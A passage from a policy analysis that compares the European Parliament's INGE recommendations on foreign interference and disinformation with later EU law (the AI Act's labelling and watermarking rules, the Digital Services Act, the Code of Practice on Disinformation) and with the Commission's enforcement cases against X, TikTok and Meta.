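The European Parliament adopted INGE's report more than eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament's ING2 resolution of June 2023 named ChatGPT and warned that such tools could make disinformation cheaper and faster to produce. Recital W of that resolution also described Chinese bot accounts as "increasingly active" on social media.

Fake accounts were already cheap, so the larger change may be in what they can write. In an analysis for the 2025 Riga experiment, Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found that newer accounts use AI-generated text and images to join conversations, whereas older spam bots posted in bulk. Cyabra has a commercial interest in the problem, but the finding is plausible because a language model can write a different, relevant reply to each post.

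The Riga researchers bought equal amounts of fake engagement for AI-generated and manually created posts. Vendors delivered it faster to the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but faster to the manually created posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels-based research group, reported in March that nearly one in three claims debunked by fact-checkers involved AI-generated or AI-manipulated content. They choose which claims to investigate, so the share among all false claims could be higher or lower.

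In 2024, American voters received phone calls in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in their state's election. Labels on social media would not have helped them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) identified another route that INGE's members did not consider, the vulnerability of AI chatbots to manipulation.

None of this evidence measures how many people changed their minds or their votes, and a fake can spread widely without persuading anyone. The evidence therefore gives stronger support to the warning about cheaper production than to any claim about election results.

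### Who has to label AI-made content?

The EU has since turned much of paragraph 53 into law, but different organisations are responsible for different parts of it.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it involves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms and search engines | Prominent marking of deepfakes, as one possible way to reduce systemic risk | Applies |
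| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generative AI | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | Applies, since 2 December for older systems |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals that use AI | Visible labels on deepfakes and some texts of public interest | Applies since 2 August |

The DSA rule is the least strict. A very large platform must reduce the systemic risks it finds, but marking deepfakes is one of the listed measures it may use to do so. The same measure includes giving users an easy way to declare that their own posts contain deepfakes.

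The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates firmer duties. Its labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. However, Recital 38 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out a four-month transition for providers whose systems were already on the market. The transition covers only machine-readable marking. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, and the law firm COBALT stressed that the transparency duties still applied from August.

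The grace period ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, but it relies on disclosure for political deepfakes.

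A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

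By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers.

The visible labels come closest to what INGE's members wanted for ordinary users. According to the law firm William Fry's summary of the Commission's guidelines, people must be able to notice these labels without special tools, so an organisation that publishes a deepfake cannot rely on the hidden marks. To count as a deepfake, the content must resemble a subject that exists or plausibly could, and it must be able to seem authentic to its likely audience. Obvious satire is treated more lightly, but the guidelines interpret that exception strictly. This gives satire less room than paragraph 55 of the INGE report might suggest, although that paragraph concerned accounts, not individual videos.

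Under the AI Act, someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the duty to visibly label deepfakes does not cover every deepfake that an ordinary user posts. The rule's purpose does extend to covert foreign operations, but they are unlikely to label their own fakes.

### How well the marks survive

Metadata is the weaker form of marking. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and some platforms strip metadata from uploaded files, as Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* noted. The code addresses part of this problem. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories must retain existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their AI systems transform a file, and must prohibit users from deliberately removing the marks.

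But platforms that merely distribute content have no equivalent duty. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) only "encouraged" platforms to preserve the marks and make them identifiable. This is a serious gap, because deepfakes usually reach voters through platforms, and uploading a deepfake may remove its metadata.

Watermarks should last longer than metadata. They slightly alter the pixels or sound in a pattern that software can recognise, so a copy can carry the mark even when the metadata is gone. The code combines watermarks with digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm PLMJ. It treats fingerprinting (storing a compact signature of a file to recognise copies later) and logs of what a system produced as supplements that are not enough on their own.

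The second draft of the code called for watermarks that survive compression and cropping. The guidelines also define robustness to include resistance to deliberate attacks, as far as is technically feasible. These requirements for providers don't show what proportion of marks will survive in practice.

Under the guidelines, providers must make tools for detecting watermarks available, with results that people can read. But the guidelines interpret a person's first "exposure" as the moment when they choose to check a file and open the tool. A voter who scrolls past an unlabelled fake may therefore learn nothing from its watermark, even if the watermark has survived, unless the platform detects it and adds a label.

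Text is harder to mark than images. A text watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses, and software needs enough words to recognise the pattern. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will use one. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words. Many social media comments are much shorter, so text watermarks are unlikely to expose most AI-written replies from fake accounts.

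An operation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers may also be able to avoid watermarks entirely. To find its accounts, platforms would need the behavioural evidence that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend, including when the accounts post and how they are linked.

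## How much of what the report asked for is in the Digital Services Act, and is it enforced?

The law now requires platforms to disclose most of what INGE's members wanted disclosed. Their stronger demands were less successful. The DSA has no general duty to take down disinformation, and it makes platforms pay for their own audits. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, in December 2025, was for disclosure failures and misleading design, not for failing to stop manipulation.

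### Did the report shape the law?

The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020. Parliament adopted its negotiating position, set out in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), on 20 January 2022, five days before INGE's committee vote. When the plenary adopted the INGE report on 9 March, Parliament had been negotiating with the Council for more than a month. The two reached a political agreement on 23 April. The DSA's duties began to apply to the first very large platforms in late August 2023.

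INGE's report therefore came too late to shape Parliament's opening position, and the plenary endorsed it only six weeks before the deal. Members had asked negotiators to take the report's platform section into account. But the Commission's original proposal already contained risk assessments, audits, advert archives and data access for researchers, so their inclusion in the final law is not evidence that INGE influenced it.

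Some INGE members worked on the DSA through other committees. Vladimír Bilčík, a Slovak EPP member, proposed changes to it with his colleague Lena Düpont in the civil liberties committee. Their changes appear in the European Parliament's *Amendments 126* (2021), dated 10 June 2021. INGE voted seven months later, so the changes cannot have resulted from its report.

Article 36, a late addition that concerns information manipulation, lets the Commission require very large platforms to take special measures in a crisis. Negotiators added it in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and INGE's platform paragraphs had not asked for it.

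### Demands and law compared

"Met" in this table means the duty exists in law, whether or not platforms comply. The numbers in the first column refer to paragraphs of the INGE report, and the articles are from the DSA unless marked otherwise.

| What members wanted | What the law contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and reduction of manipulation risks, including those from ranking and adverts (47, 50) | Articles 34 and 35: yearly risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks | Met |
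| Monitoring of trending posts in each country, with suspected interference reported to authorities (50) | No general duty | Not met |
| Information about how algorithms work (58) | Articles 27, 38 and 40: main ranking criteria for users, a feed without profiling, explanations for regulators | Met |
| Searchable advert archives showing targets and payers (58) | Article 39 | Met |
| Archives of moderated and deleted content (58) | Article 24: a public database of platforms' reasons for restricting posts, without the posts | Partly met |
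| Data for researchers, the media and civil society (58) | Article 40: access for researchers, including some at non-profit groups | Partly met |
| Limits on micro-targeting, especially in political adverts (49) | Article 26 and Regulation 2024/900: no profiling with sensitive data, and consent for targeting political adverts | Partly met |
| Reports on moderation and fact-checking by country and language (51, 52) | Article 42: moderators by official EU language, users by country | Partly met |
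| Channels for reporting disinformation, and appeals (57) | Articles 16, 20 and 21: reports of illegal content, appeals against moderation decisions | Partly met |
| Audits certified by the Commission and not funded by the platform (63) | Article 37: yearly audits at the platform's expense | Partly met |
| Strong national coordinators (63) | Articles 49 and 50 | Met |
| Rules for sellers of fake engagement (54) | None in the DSA | Not met |
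| Removal of disinformation (60) | No general duty | Not met |

The DSA also leaves engagement-based business models in place. It goes further than paragraph 58 in one respect, because Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile the user. This version need not be chronological, so a list of the posts most popular with all users would qualify, and it could still favour posts that make people angry.

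Researchers can ask a platform directly for public posts. To get internal data, they apply to the national coordinator, who checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and then sends the platform a request. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Journalists have no equivalent right, although members had asked for the media to be included.

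Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers adverts for candidates and also some adverts about issues, which members had asked the Commission to consider including. Google and Meta decided to stop selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply.

The rules on language are narrower than members wanted. A platform must report how many moderators work in Latvian, for example, but not how much it spends on fact-checking in Latvia. Article 42 also omits the regional and diaspora languages mentioned in paragraph 52.

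National coordinators supervise the smaller platforms and help the Commission supervise the largest. In May 2025 the Commission referred Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice because they had not appointed a coordinator or had not given it enough power.

### Who should pay the auditors?

Under Article 37, each very large platform must hire an independent organisation every year to check whether it complies with the DSA. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

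In paragraph 63, members argued that auditors cannot be independent if individual platforms fund them. The worry is that an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Article 37 tries to limit this by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. It also bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or from selling it related services in the year before or after the audit. Ordinary company audits are similar, in that the company pays and the law restricts conflicts of interest.

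These rules don't remove the incentive, because the platform still chooses the auditor. Under Article 43, very large platforms already pay the Commission a fee towards their supervision. Lawmakers could have funded audits from a similar fee and had the Commission assign the auditors, which would have met members' objection without charging taxpayers. But the Commission doesn't have to accept an auditor's conclusions, and it can demand documents and inspect a company itself.

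### Must platforms remove false posts?

In paragraph 60, members called for a legal duty to prevent the amplification of disinformation "to the greatest extent possible" once it is detected, and for consequences for platforms that don't take it down. There was no general requirement to remove disinformation, and the DSA did not create one.

The DSA treats illegal and lawful posts differently. Suppose someone falsely posts that a candidate has withdrawn from an election. If national law bans such a claim, anyone can report the post as illegal. A platform that knows it is hosting illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. If the post is lawful, the DSA doesn't require the platform to remove it. But a very large platform must assess whether its service creates a systemic risk to elections, for instance because its algorithm spreads such claims or fake accounts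 can easily boost them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which could include changing the algorithm or acting against the accounts.

The platform may also remove the post under its own terms. If it does, it must normally tell the user why, and the user can appeal to the platform and then to an outside dispute body.

This fits paragraph 56 of the INGE report much better than paragraph 60. In paragraph 56, Members warned against arbitrary removal of legal content and urged caution about automated filters and suspending real people's accounts. A takedown duty would have worked against these aims, because platforms handling millions of posts would have had to rely on filters and would have had a reason to delete anything doubtful.

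The demand that platforms take down disinformation may not have been a priority for Parliament as a whole. Parliament's own summary, *Foreign disinformation* (2022), lists twelve recommendations about platforms. These include changing algorithms and suspending inauthentic accounts, but none would require platforms to remove disinformation.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of voluntary promises by technology and advertising companies. INGE's members accepted that it had led to improvements, but wrote in recital AM that relying on platforms' goodwill was "neither working nor effective". They had several complaints about the revision then under way:

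- Companies and the Commission had done most of the drafting, without properly consulting Parliament (paragraph 65).
- The commitments were still voluntary (paragraph 66).
- The public could not see who attended the meetings that monitored compliance, or what they decided (paragraph 69).

Members also complained that the Code's revision would be finished before INGE's work was, but INGE ended first. Its mandate lapsed on 23 March 2022, according to EU Reporter (2022), and companies signed the strengthened Code on 16 June.

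The new version met some of the demands. Signatories agreed to report data for individual member states, which members had wanted in paragraph 64, and media regulators joined a permanent task force. But companies could still choose which commitments to sign. The European Parliament criticised this in its ING2 resolution of June 2023, and named Apple, Amazon and Telegram among the companies that had not signed. Twitter had left the Code a few days before the resolution.

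ING2's members wanted the Code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, with audits. They cited Article 28, which covered audits in the Commission's 2020 proposal. In the final law, audits are in Article 37, and Article 28 covers the protection of children.

The Commission and the board of national coordinators approved the change in February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. Auditors now check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they have signed, and the Commission can use the Code as a benchmark when judging how well they reduce disinformation risks. A platform can still refuse to join, though an unexplained refusal can count against it in a DSA case. The Code is stronger than the one INGE criticised, but it does not contain the "binding commitments" members wanted for every platform.

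ING2's members also proposed suspending platforms that systematically break their promises under the Code. The DSA does not allow this. A court may temporarily restrict access to a platform, but only as a last resort for persistent infringements that cause serious harm and involve a crime threatening people's lives or safety.

### The Commission's answer to Parliament

Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president for values and transparency, was due to discuss INGE's recommendations with ING2 on 30 June 2022. The European Parliament's *Newsletter* (2022) listed the revised Code among the expected topics. The Commission responded in writing two months later.

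INGE mainly asked for a coordinated EU strategy against foreign interference. The Commission in effect declined to write a new one. According to the European Parliament, the Commission suggested in its response that such a strategy already existed "de facto" through coordination between the EU's institutions.

In December 2023, the European Commission sounded more sympathetic, writing in *Defence of Democracy* (2023) that it shared many of Parliament's concerns, including the need for a coordinated strategy. But the main proposal in that package, a transparency law for organisations that lobby on behalf of foreign governments, did not add new duties for platforms.

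Parliament also complained, in recital Z of the ING2 resolution, that "important structural shortcomings" still helped people to manipulate information through platforms, and in recital AL it wanted some of the DSA's rules extended to smaller services. It blamed platforms' inaction on a lack of binding rules, but it made this complaint too early to be judging the DSA, whose duties did not apply to any very large platform until almost three months later.

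### What has the Commission enforced?

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before any final decision.

| Company | Subject and DSA articles | Main step | INGE demand tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Blue checkmarks, advert archive, data access (25, 39, 40) | Infringement decision and €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Account labels, advert archives, research data (47, 58) |
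| X | Grok and recommender systems (34, 35) | Investigation opened and an earlier one extended, 26 January 2026 | Risk reduction, testing of algorithms (47, 61) |
| TikTok | Advert archive (39) | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | Advert archives (58) |
| TikTok | Elections (34, 35) | Investigation opened, 17 December 2024 | Risk reduction, inauthentic accounts (47, 60) |
| TikTok | Addictive design (34, 35) | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 February 2026 | Addictive ranking (59) |
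| Meta | Disinformation and deceptive adverts (34, 35) | Investigation opened, 30 April 2024 | Risk reduction (47, 50) |
| Meta | Reporting, appeals, data access (16, 20, 25, 40) | Preliminary findings of breaches, 24 October 2025 | Reporting channels, appeals, research data (57, 58) |

The X fine was the first under the DSA. X sells blue checkmarks that used to indicate a verified identity, and the Commission found that this misleads users because X does not meaningfully check who is behind the accounts. The DSA does not require platforms to verify their users, but Article 25 bans designs that deceive users. ING2's members made a similar complaint in 2023, noting that the Taliban had been able to buy verified status.

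The Commission also found that X's advert archive left out important information, including the topic of an advert and the legal entity that paid for it. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Members wanted paragraph 58 to prevent almost exactly these problems. X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The decision did not settle the part of the investigation closest to INGE's subject, which concerns X's measures against illegal content and information manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission extended that investigation to cover X's recommender systems, including its switch to one based on Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the same time it opened a new case on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of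 real people.

TikTok promised to show adverts in its archive in full, to update the archive within 24 hours and to disclose the targeting criteria that advertisers chose. The election case against TikTok is a much harder test of enforcement. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, after the intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The Commission opened an investigation eleven days later into whether TikTok had done enough to stop people manipulating its recommender system and to control paid political content.

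In the addictive design case, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. This is the closest the DSA has come to addressing paragraph 59, where members called addictive ranking a systemic threat. But the Commission was concerned about users' health, especially children's, rather than foreign interference. In another case about addictive design, TikTok had already agreed in August 2024 to withdraw a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, 105 days after the Commission opened the case.

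The Meta investigation of April 2024 covers deceptive adverts, disinformation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A year earlier, ING2's members had described a campaign of this kind, in which a Russian network ran more than 60 websites that imitated European news organisations. The Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 were about simpler matters. It said that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and did not let users properly explain their appeals. It also said that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

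Breaches of the disclosure rules are easier to prove than a failure to act against election manipulation. An official can open an advert archive and see that the payer's name is missing. To show that a platform did too little about manipulation, the Commission must establish what the risk was, what the platform did about it and why that was not enough. This can be difficult because researchers still disagree, for example, about how much ranking algorithms change people's politics.

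### Is the DSA censorship?

The strongest attacks on the DSA have come from the United States. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) argued that the law forces large platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide, and so to censor Americans. The committee also accused European regulators of targeting core political speech. The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, so the argument about worldwide effects depends on how companies operate. A company may find it cheaper to have one set of rules for everyone.

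US Vice President JD Vance made the same argument against the X fine, which he said was for "not engaging in censorship". He was wrong about this case, because none of the three breaches was a failure to remove posts, and X could correct all of them without deleting anything.

Later that month, the US government went further and imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had appeared before INGE. Another was Clare Melford, who co-founded the Global Disinformation Index, the source of INGE's figure for advertising income.

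The Commission replies that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU and national laws, does not require platforms to remove lawful posts, and gives users rights to an explanation and an appeal. The act's text supports this. Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks that platforms must assess, so a platform that deletes too much could also be in breach.

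But critics can find stronger evidence in the Commission's conduct than in the DSA's text. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, Breton sent platforms public letters that conflated illegal content with disinformation. Civil liberties groups including Access Now and Article 19 objected that the DSA treats the two differently. In August 2024, he wrote to Musk before Musk's interview with Donald Trump on X, warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners.

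It is reasonable to worry that the Commission, a political body, is the main enforcer for the largest platforms. A public letter of warning from the official in charge of enforcement can push a company to remove lawful posts without a formal order. Courts can review the Commission's decisions, but they can do little about such a letter. "Civic discourse", one of the subjects that Article 34 protects, is also vague enough to leave the Commission a lot of discretion. In paragraph 56, INGE's members wanted "independent democratic oversight" of decisions to remove politicians' accounts.

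Parliament has engaged with the American criticism. The European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the committee invited a US congressman in response to another House Judiciary Committee report.

### Is enforcement too slow?

Many members of Parliament have the opposite complaint. Before the 2024 European elections, a group of them asked the Commission for extra measures against disinformation on social media. According to *European Commission shrugs off MEPs calls to address social media disinformation risk*, the commissioners answered that they were monitoring compliance and had issued election guidelines in March. They added that any decision to impose extra measures should rest on "facts and high-quality evidence".

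On 2 May 2025, twenty liberal and centre-left members demanded an update on the X investigation, which the Commission had opened in December 2023. Agence Europe's *Legislation on digital services* quotes their warning that a "500-day delay" risked undermining the DSA's credibility. The Commission took another seven months to reach a decision, which covered only part of the case.

Europe.Table's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that, less than two weeks after the fine, another group of members called on the Commission to enforce the DSA more systematically. They regarded business models based on hate as dangerous, which was close to INGE's argument in 2022.

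Some of the delay is justified. X can challenge every finding in court, and a rushed decision on what counts as manipulation would strengthen the case that the DSA is a tool of censorship. These reasons are weaker for the advert archive and the barriers to researchers. The Commission published its preliminary findings on both in July 2024, then took nearly 17 more months to issue the fine. During that time, researchers lacked data that could have helped show whether X was reducing manipulation.
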